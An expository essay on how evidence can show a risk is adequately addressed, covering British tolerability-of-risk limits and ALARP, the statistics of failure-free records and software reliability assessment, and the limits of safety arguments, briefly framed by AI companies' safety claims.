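# Can a safety field certify its own success? What would show that a risk has been adequately addressed

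## What it means to call a risk solved

Safety certification means declaring, on stated evidence, that a technology or activity meets a rule for how much risk is acceptable. Regulators certify aircraft, license nuclear reactors and approve drugs, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. Much of the evidence for such declarations comes from the people responsible for reducing the risk. That evidence is also awkward, because when safety work succeeds, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't occur. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now make similar claims about their own systems. What evidence could show that a risk has been adequately addressed, and can the field that did the work certify its own success?

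A risk is *solved* when it stays negligible without continuing effort against it, and *managed* when it stays at an accepted level only while people keep working on it. Smallpox is a solved risk because it no longer circulates and has not come back since countries stopped routine vaccination. Fatal airline crashes are a managed risk. They are rare because of the work of thousands of mechanics, controllers, inspectors and pilots, and they would become more common if that work stopped.

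Calling a risk solved means predicting that it will stay away even after the funding and staff are gone, while calling it managed means predicting that it will stay low as long as they remain. The second prediction is therefore partly about budgets, training and institutions. A run of years without smallpox looks the same on a chart as a run of years without plane crashes, but the first supports the claim that a risk is solved and the second supports only the claim that it is managed.

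A risk can be called solved or adequately addressed without being zero. *What is hazardous?* (Healy, 1978) listed six things that anyone defining an acceptable risk has to reckon with, and the first was that nothing is absolutely safe. Regulators therefore use "safe" roughly as *Of acceptable risk* (Lowrance, 1976) defined it, to mean that people judge a thing's risks to be acceptable. Every certificate of safety combines an estimate of the risk with a decision to accept it. The estimate comes from measurements, such as how often a relief valve sticks, how many people live downwind and what dose they would receive. The decision is a value judgement, and no further data about the valve will settle it. A toxicologist knows more than her neighbours about the estimate but has no special standing on the decision.

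Experts who certify that a risk is solved may therefore settle a public question as well as a technical one. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues made this point in a 1981 book on acceptable risk. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) used it to criticize the idea of a "de minimis" risk, one so low that regulators can ignore it. He argued that nobody should judge a risk without considering the benefits of the technology that creates it and the views of everyone who may be exposed. A one-in-a-million chance of death may be acceptable in exchange for electricity, but it is not obviously acceptable if the technology brings no benefit or benefits only other people.

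*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how Britain's regulator of risks from work, the Health and Safety Executive, reaches decisions, describes a case that gives the objection some weight. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the Health and Safety Commission consulted the public on a licensing scheme for firms that sell adventure activities. The Commission noted in its consultation paper that the historic risk of death was low and that governments normally keep licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plant. Those consulted still favoured the scheme, and it took effect in April 1996. The public may have been wrong, but nobody could have inferred its answer from the fatality rate.

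Experts can still certify that a risk meets an acceptance rule, but the rule needs to come from someone else. HSE tried to maintain this separation in nuclear power by examining only the safeguards and leaving Parliament to weigh the industry's benefits against its risks. *Managing risks to the public*, a UK government guide to appraising safety measures, recommends that decision makers explicitly involve the public alongside the technical analysis. Public involvement is a partial remedy, since someone still has to write the rule.

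### Three forms of acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is a rule that sets the acceptable level of risk and the confidence required. It is fixed in advance because a team that chooses its criterion after seeing its results can always choose one it passes.

The simplest criterion is an absolute number, such as a yearly probability of death that no individual may exceed, or the figure aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Anyone can check a claim against such a limit, and it sets the same minimum of protection for everyone, which is why HSE classes such limits as "equity-based". But HSE also notes that analysts who must prove that nobody exceeds a limit tend to reason from unrealistic worst cases, and so overstate the risk. Stating a limit also doesn't justify choosing that number rather than one ten times larger.

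One reason to call a risk solved is that it compares well with risks people already tolerate. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* describes Chauncey Starr's 1969 proposal to compare the risk of an industrial activity with the risks people already run, separating voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones. The method's weakness is that people live with many risks they never agreed to.

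Comparisons also tend to become absolute numbers. Parliament discussed reports on the danger from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE used that decision to derive a general criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure reflects what one group of ministers was willing to accept at one place, although it looks like an engineering result.

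The remaining form weighs the risk against a benefit, as drug regulators do when they approve a medicine with known side effects. In industrial safety, this usually means comparing the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent. HSE objects that this form sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit to the many would justify any risk to the few who bear it.

HSE lists one more kind of rule, which requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. This rule also relies on comparison, but with the precautions others take rather than the dangers they live with. HSE notes that, applied strictly, it would make furniture workshops install the clean-room technology used in pharmaceutical factories.

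### The British limits on risk of death

HSE's Tolerability of Risk framework combines these forms and sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask for further action. Those in the middle are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of a benefit, provided the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviewed periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same framework to reactors and says of this middle region that "Tolerability does not mean acceptability" (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024).

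HSE gives numerical values to the boundaries for the risk of death. The table lists them alongside the actual rates HSE gives for Great Britain. The worker rates are for 1999/2000, and the gas figure is for 1994/95 to 1998/99.

| Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit of the tolerable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit of the tolerable for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society" |
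| 1 in 12,984 | Actual rate, agriculture, forestry and fishing (without sea fishing) |
| 1 in 14,564 | Actual rate, mining and quarrying, with offshore oil and gas |
| 1 in 21,438 | Actual rate, construction |
| 1 in 388,565 | Actual rate, service industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of the broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike |
| 1 in 1,510,000 | Actual rate, public, from fire, explosion or carbon monoxide in the use of gas |

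HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because even the most dangerous industries have risks far below them. It defends the one-in-a-million boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is ten thousand times higher, at about one in a hundred a year averaged over a lifetime. In its earlier booklet on nuclear power stations, HSE warned that extending the approach to other industries did not mean setting precisely the same limits for all of them.

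The gas figure is below the broadly acceptable line, but in a population of about 57 million it amounts to between 35 and 40 deaths a year. HSE kept enforcing the law and publicising annual appliance checks because some landlords skipped them, leaving their tenants, often young people, at much higher risk than average. The risk is therefore managed rather than solved, even though it is low. By HSE's own description, the broadly acceptable region includes both activities that are inherently not very hazardous and hazardous activities that people can readily control, and a criterion based only on the level of risk cannot distinguish between them.

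For most industrial risks, the working rule is the legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats this as the same test as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The courts weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Whoever creates the risk must take the precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. No court has defined how much disproportion is gross, and ONR has no formula for it. ONR starts from a factor of ten for high risks, which was suggested in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor.

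Suppose a plant has 100 workers, each with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, and a new guard would cut that risk to 1 in 2,500. The reduction is 0.0001 per worker per year, so over 20 years the guard would prevent an average of 0.0001 × 100 × 20 = 0.2 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the benefit about £200,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, the owner must buy the guard unless it costs more than about £2 million.

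The limits remain in force as policy. HSE has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and in June 2025 was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors. But in the current account of its regulatory approach, HSE states that the principles of the framework, which dates from 1988, have "not altered" and that it still relies on them. The framework binds nobody outside the regulator. As ONR explains, no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable; the law requires whatever risk reduction is reasonably practicable, even when the risk is below one in a million.

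### Four questions inside one claim

Someone who says a risk is under control is answering four questions: how low the risk is, how sure anyone can be of that, what uses and period the claim covers, and who is entitled to make it. People often mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the rest.

Software testing shows most plainly that the level of risk claimed is separate from the confidence in that claim. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, cites a result that 4.61 million tests without a failure support, at 99 per cent confidence, the claim that a program fails no more than once in a million uses. About three million would support the same claim at 95 per cent confidence. Published figures often hide this difference. The Open University warns its students that a one-in-a-million risk estimate is an upper bound, so the true risk is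 probably lower and may be nil. ONR draws a related contrast between two kinds of nuclear risk with the same numerical estimate. Small, frequent accidents leave a record from which to estimate the risk, whereas rare, severe ones leave very little, so the estimate relies on scientific knowledge near its limits.

The uses matter because every figure comes from a particular set of conditions. Ashmore's 4.61 million tests support the claim only if the test inputs match those the software will meet in service, and they would not reveal that the engineers had specified the wrong behaviour. Older HSE guidance asks firms to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security, on the ground that intelligent adversaries plan deliberately and their attacks do not lend themselves to numerical estimates as equipment failures do.

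ONR expects operators to compare old plants periodically with modern standards, because technology, costs and the lessons of accidents change what counts as good practice. A certificate for a managed risk is therefore valid only for a limited period. British nuclear law also has something close to a certificate for a solved risk. The holder of a nuclear site licence stays responsible for the site until the radioactivity left there, above natural background, gives the most exposed person a yearly risk of death below one in a million.

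The operator of a British reactor has to demonstrate that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator, ONR, judges the demonstration. Who should set the standard for that judgement is now openly disputed. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that "the Government, not individual regulators" must define what risk the nation tolerates. It blamed delay and cost on overcautious regulators, and also on operators, who overcomplicate their designs to avoid an argument with the regulator. A regulator that is held responsible for accidents but not for costs has reason to set the standard too strictly. The usual worry about experts certifying their own work is the opposite, since a body that pays for safety measures has reason to set the standard too loosely.

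The Taskforce also wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". The law firm Burges Salmon traces that proposal to a court's remark that the gross-disproportion test was "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In March 2026 the government promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the framework, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. If the law came to require a factor near one, the owner of the invented plant could refuse any guard that cost much more than £200,000 and still pass, with his workers' risk unchanged at 1 in 2,000. The old test obliged him to spend up to £2 million.

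## What a record without failures can prove

A machine that has run a thousand times without failing may have a failure rate of zero, but it may also have a rate of one in two thousand, since a machine with that rate would get through a thousand runs more often than not. A failure-free record, meaning a period of testing or use in which nobody saw the failure in question, rules out only failure rates high enough that someone would probably have seen a failure already. A longer record rules out lower rates.

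### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and assume that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still believable, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95 times in 100, so statisticians call 3/n the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read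 of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The same arithmetic gives the three million and 4.61 million clean tests in Ashmore's example.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had such a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78 per cent of the time. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a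 serious reaction to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the new agent is no worse.

The bound is pessimistic, which can mislead when an analyst uses it in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A pessimistic bound can also understate a danger if it overstates how often a test gives false alarms, as happened with Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's upper bound on the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder is below 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues used a realistic estimate of that rate and got about 5 per cent.

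### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of trials. T hours without a failure support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of at most 3/T failures per hour. Aviation regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing, at the same confidence, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

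The limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that it corresponds to a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has even one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Those figures imply that the whole fleet flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. But to prove beforehand that a system meets the limit, the manufacturer would have to test it for thirty times that long.

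Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but usually not to a practical length. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about a billion hours, or 114,155 years. Ten thousand copies would reduce that to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford more than ten. The test would also have to continue past the first failure, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

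Testing is more practical for safety systems that do nothing until a demand arrives, because a tester can simulate demands much faster than they occur in service. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a day, and that can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, needs only 1.32 years of testing for the same requirement. A flight-control computer already reads ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

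The emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors are of the favourable kind, and their reliability requirements are also more modest. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) calculates that 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. He reports that engineers ran a test on the larger scale for the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Testing can therefore demonstrate moderate levels of reliability, but it stops being feasible somewhere between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in a billion hours.

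### Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement

Developers usually run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and failures become rarer. Engineers fit curves, called reliability growth models, to this improvement to estimate how reliable the program has become without testing the latest version for a hundred thousand years.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after developers removed one bug, 0.11 after two, 0.0026 after three and 0.00077 after six. A straight line fits the logarithms of these figures fairly well and implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by a factor of about four. For the ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second, the program needs a failure probability of about 2.8 in a million billion per input, which the fitted line reaches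 after 23 repairs.

But they first have to find the 23rd bug, which, according to the same line, appears about once in 10^14 inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the line, which was fitted to six points between 0.98 and 0.00077, staying straight for another eleven powers of ten.

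Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood also cites data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

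Fixing one bug may also introduce another, and the record before the repair puts no limit on how bad the new one is. Littlewood considers this a more serious objection than the long waits because it applies at any level of reliability. His cautious remedy is to treat the repaired program as new and count failure-free running only from the last repair, so the tester again relies on a failure-free record and its 3/n bound.

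### Even odds of lasting as long again

The rule of three bounds the failure rate, but a passenger or regulator would rather know the chance that the system survives its next period of use. Littlewood and Strigini estimate this chance with Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a prior, a probability for each possible state of affairs, and revises it in light of new evidence.

Suppose the observer knows nothing in advance and gives every possible failure rate λ the same weight. A system with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt0) of running for t0 hours without failing. After t0 clean hours, the weight on each rate therefore shrinks in that proportion, so that high rates nearly vanish and low ones survive. The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt), averaged over the rates with their new weights, and the average comes to

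t0 / (t0 + t)

If an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another ten is 99 per cent. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and for another 9,000 it is 10 per cent. However long the record, the odds of lasting as long again are even, so an observer with no other knowledge who wants even odds that a system will last another billion hours has to watch it run for a billion hours first.

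The paper acknowledges that assuming this much ignorance is unrealistic. It therefore works out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that just suffices, the observer gives the system a 45.8 per cent chance before the test begins, and the test raises this to 50. Under another, the starting figure is 49.9 per cent. In both cases the observer had nearly all of this confidence before the test, which added a few percentage points at most.

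Winkler and colleagues show the importance of the prior with a medical example. Statisticians use several priors that are meant to express ignorance, and the choice between them hardly matters when there are a reasonable number of failures on record, but it matters a great deal when there are none. For the 167 patients, a family of such priors gives upper bounds anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent. The most familiar prior, which gives all probabilities equal weight, also implies that the new agent is as likely as not to injure more than half the patients who receive it, which no radiologist believes. If doctors instead expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times as risky, the bound after 167 patients without an injury is 0.11 per cent.

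That is a sixteenfold improvement, and it came from an opinion about contrast agents. The opinion is reasonable because doctors had long experience of a similar product. Anyone who makes the same argument for a new kind of critical software has to explain what their opinion is based on.

### Process, redundancy and proof

The usual answer is good engineering practice, meaning that the company followed a demanding development process and its earlier products turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record justifies. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project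 resembles the old ones, and nobody has a measure of how closely building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire one. It also assumes that someone knows the earlier products were successes, when "success" means a reliability too high to confirm by observation.

This is implicit in aviation's own software guidance, which prescribes good practice but sets no numerical requirements for software, because the available methods of estimating the probability of remaining errors were judged untrustworthy. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient to achieve a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

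Redundancy looks more promising because it works so well for hardware, but Butler and Finelli show that for software the whole gain depends on the versions failing independently. In this approach, three teams write the same program separately, all three versions run, and a majority vote decides each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, from versions that a laboratory can test. Without independence, the failure probability for an hour's running could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

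Separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Redundant versions are still more reliable than a single one on average, but engineers would have to measure the gain for a particular system, and at very high reliability that measurement takes as long as the original test.

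Littlewood and Strigini raise two doubts about whether a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification removes the need for statistics. People and proof-checking software make errors, and an assessor can't use a faulty proof to estimate how often the program fails. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 they thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any.

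They also considered combining different kinds of evidence. A good process followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but by their reckoning not dramatically more, because the good process supplies only a moderate prior for the test. They conclude that engineers may well build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours, but won't know that they have until it has been in service for a very long time.

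### A probability of no fault at all

The main reply is that every calculation above spreads belief over a range of failure rates and gives no special weight to a rate of exactly zero. Software does not wear out, so if it contains no fault that could cause the failure in question, it will never fail in that way. An assessor who can justify a decent probability that no such fault exists has a kind of prior that the earlier calculations left out.

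Littlewood applied the idea to a reactor with two shutdown systems, such as Sizewell B, which has a primary system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, which testers can check, and the backup has a one in a hundred chance of containing any fault. Even if a faulty backup always fails when the primary does, both fail together at most once in a million demands, provided that whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to whether the primary fails. Testing that figure directly would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. In practice, the evidence didn't support even the 1 in 10,000 figure for the primary. The assessors agreed to claim one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 that the design had originally called for.

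Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, turned the idea into a general method called conservative Bayesian inference. They wanted to avoid asking the assessor for a full prior, which they doubt experts can state well. Weather forecasters and bookmakers have a proven record of judging probabilities, but they make forecasts daily and soon learn whether they were right, while an expert on critical software sees few products and almost never learns their true failure rates. So the assessor states only the probability that the software has no fault, and the method fills in the rest of the prior with whichever assumption gives the worst forecast.

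Take a probability of 0.9 that a protection system has no fault, and a record of 1,000 clean demands. In the remaining tenth of cases there is a fault, and the system fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure on the next demand as

0.1 × q × (1 − q)^1000 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000]

If q were large, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the clean record nearly rules out such a fault. If q were tiny, the system would be very unlikely to fail on the next demand anyway. The worst value is in between, at about one in 1,000, where a fault is dangerous but could easily have stayed hidden. With that q, a faulty system gets through 1,000 demands about 35 per cent of the time, so the clean record cuts the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 3.8 per cent. Multiplying 3.8 per cent by one in 1,000 gives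 a chance of failure on the next demand of about 4 in 100,000, and no other value of q gives a higher one. An assessor who started from ignorance would put that chance at about 1 in 1,000 after the same 1,000 demands, some 25 times higher.

The table applies the formula to other starting probabilities. Its first row is an estimate from a uniform prior, and the other rows are worst cases.

| Probability of no fault, before testing | Chance of failure on the next demand, after 1,000 clean demands | Chance of surviving another 1,000 |
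|---|---|---|
| No claim made | About 100 in 100,000 | About 50% |
| 0.5 | At most 28 in 100,000 | At least 83% |
| 0.9 | At most 4 in 100,000 | At least 97% |
| 0.99 | At most 0.4 in 100,000 | At least 99.7% |

The last column shows what the assessor gains over the long run. Starting from ignorance, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens, but with a probability of 0.9 that there is no fault, it never falls below 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a 90 per cent probability of no catastrophic fault would by itself meet the regulators' verbal standard for an airliner, that such a failure should not be expected in the life of all aircraft of the type. They don't think that would satisfy anyone on its own. If a system with a fault had a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster on every flight, no regulator should accept it, so the manufacturer would still need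 evidence that even a faulty system fails rarely. That evidence can be far less than a billion hours, and each year of service without failures then adds to it.

Zhao and colleagues later extended the method to find worst cases for bounds on the failure probability itself, and Littlewood and colleagues extended it to a system that replaces an older one and that its makers believe to be better. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that covers assessors who can state probabilities for several ranges of failure rate. Its results also show that the method offers little to an assessor with little prior knowledge. To claim a 99 per cent chance that a system will handle the next 46 demands without failing, an observer with a uniform prior needs a record of 4,602 demands without a failure.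 An observer who commits only to a few coarse features of that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861.

With the uniform prior, a single failure roughly doubles the total number of demands required, on the cautious assumption that the repair changed nothing. If an assessor has claimed only a probability of no fault, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes came before or come later. This is because the failure proves that there was a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a fault might be. To avoid this, the assessor needs separate evidence that a faulty version would still be very reliable. The calculation also assumes that each demand is independent of the last, and earlier work by Salako and Zhao found that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably.

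### Where the 0.9 could come from

The argument now depends on the starting probability that the product has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a figure for it. The assessor could cite similar products from the same organisation that all proved free of faults. If there are n such products, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the probability, so eight products give 0.9. Or the assessor could combine an estimate of how many faults the developers made with the share that checking is known to catch. If programs of this kind average two faults before checking, and checking catches 95 per cent of them, an average of 0.1 remain. The chance that none remain is then about 90 per cent, if faults occur independently.

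Both routes depend on knowing that past products had no faults, or how many they had, and nobody can know this for certain. People know only that the products passed close inspection and ran for a long time without trouble, which is another failure-free record with the limits described above. Strigini and Povyakalo partly solve this by treating such products as "quasi-fault-free", with a failure probability that is very low but perhaps not zero. The forecasts then stay good for a long period rather than forever. As with any statistical forecast, it remains uncertain whether the new product resembles the old ones.

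*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experiment to test whether, and how often, the industry's standards produce fault-free software. The theory to be tested is that following a standard justifies some confidence that the software has no faults, and that this confidence supports a cautious forecast of failure-free running. Slides for the same work, *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini), leave open how to measure that confidence. Eleven years later, Salako and Muhammad still list deriving even partial priors from varied evidence as future work, and they note that such priors will strongly influence the result for extremely high reliability.

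So the reply is mathematically correct that a clean record is worth far more to someone with good reason to think the system is faultless. But the developers' own confidence isn't a good reason. A track record could be one only if it comes from products that someone not involved in the calculation searched for faults, thoroughly enough to have found them.

### How much finding nothing should count

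Interpreting a record without failures is one case of the wider problem of interpreting a search that finds nothing. Inspectors often find no cracks, auditors no fraud and testers no bugs. How much this should reassure anyone depends on the search's detection power, the probability that it would find a problem if one existed.

Call the probability of a problem before the search π, and the detection power d. There are two ways to find nothing. Either there is a problem and the search missed it, which has probability π(1 − d), or there is no problem, which has probability 1 − π. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a problem exists after it has found nothing is

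π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that there is a problem by 1 − d, where d is the search's power. A power of 0.99 divides the odds by 100, while a power of 0.1 lowers them by only 10%.

The 4,600 clean demands on a shutdown system are a case with high power. Suppose an assessor thinks the system is equally likely to be sound or to have a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 demands. Such a fault would cause no failures in 4,600 demands only 1 per cent of the time, so d is 0.99. The clean record therefore lowers the probability of the fault from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

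Butler and Finelli describe a test of redundant software that illustrates low statistical power. Each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures would be extremely rare if the versions were independent. However, a shared weakness makes two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers test for 100 years and see no joint failure. This is only weak evidence of independence, because 100 years is about 876,000 hours, and the chance of catching the weakness in that time is about 8 per cent. An assessor who initially put the chance of a shared weakness at 50 per cent should lower it only to 48 per cent.

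A test's power is always relative to a particular problem. The 4,600 demands that almost rule out a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 demands have a power of less than 5 per cent against one that does so once in 100,000. In *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) called the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault "testability", and used it to set rules for accepting critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo later objected that one usually can't show that testability is above a given level, because that would require showing that any possible fault would cause failures at or above a certain rate. A test's power against a hazard that was missing from the list is also unknown.

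Doubt about a search's power can greatly weaken the evidence from finding nothing. Suppose the assessor thinks the search is equally likely to have a power of 0.99 or to be unable to detect the problem at all, for instance because the test inputs never include the conditions that trigger it. The average power is then about 0.5, and finding nothing lowers the probability of a problem from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. If the power were known to be 0.99, the probability would fall to 1 per cent. Repeating the same search hardly helps, because a search that cannot detect the problem will miss it every time. However many times the assessor runs it, the probability never falls below one in three. To get lower, the testers have to check the search itself, for example by planting faults of the relevant kind and counting how many it finds.

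## Failures nobody has thought of

When testers plant faults to check a search, they learn only how well it finds the kinds of fault they thought to plant. Anyone who says a risk has been dealt with is also making a claim about conditions the testers never tried and kinds of failure nobody foresaw.

A bounded negative, such as "no weld in this pipe has a crack longer than two millimetres", can be shown. The number of welds is fixed, everyone agrees what counts as a crack, and an inspector can scan every weld and measure how often her scanner catches a crack of that length. "Nothing else can go wrong with this pipe" is an open negative. The list of things to look for has no end, so she can't say what share of it she has covered. The harms that trials missed in new drugs and the reactor accidents absent from risk models were failures nobody had listed. Investigators can still estimate how much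 of such a list remains from the rate at which new items turn up, and occasionally someone finds an argument that doesn't depend on the list.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose testers run a program 10,000 times and sort the failures into kinds. Some kinds turn up again and again, and five turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure never seen before at about

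(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs) = 5 / 10,000

or one in 2,000. To see why, set aside one of the 10,000 runs at random and ask whether its result would be a new kind of failure to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. It would be new only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of five runs in 10,000. The next run stands in almost the same relation to the runs before it.

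The estimate covers all the unseen kinds of failure together and doesn't show how many there are. Suppose the program has 1,000 bugs, each of which causes a failure once in two million runs. In 10,000 runs, about five of them will show up, almost certainly once each. If the developers fix all five, the chance of failure on the next run falls by only half a per cent, from one in 2,000 to about one in 2,010.

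Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to record. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each test input as a specimen and each kind of program behaviour as a species. On this view, software resembles a habitat with a great many very rare species.

The method is most useful when a test campaign has found no errors, because the species don't have to be failures. Testers can also count harmless behaviours, such as which parts of the code an input runs. An input that exposes the first error would show a new behaviour, so the chance of an error is no higher than the chance of a new behaviour. This holds only if the testers' categories are fine enough for an error to register as something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes this upper bound as a measure of residual risk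 and describes how to project what it would be after more test runs. The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs, whereas this bound also uses what the program did during them.

The estimate also assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the earlier ones. This can be false even during testing. Many automatic testing tools choose new inputs based on what earlier inputs uncovered, and *STADS* warns that this can produce surges of discoveries after a quiet spell. The problem is worse once the program is in use. Suppose 2 per cent of real use involves conditions that the testers never tried. The estimate of one in 2,000 still applies to the other 98 per cent, but there is no estimate for the 2 per cent, and every one of those uses might fail. The chance of a new kind of failure could then be as high as about one in 49.

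### When the safety argument is wrong

For the rarest disasters the evidence is usually a calculation rather than a test, and the unforeseen failure may be in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the consequence. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), because its authors can't include the chance that their own argument is wrong.

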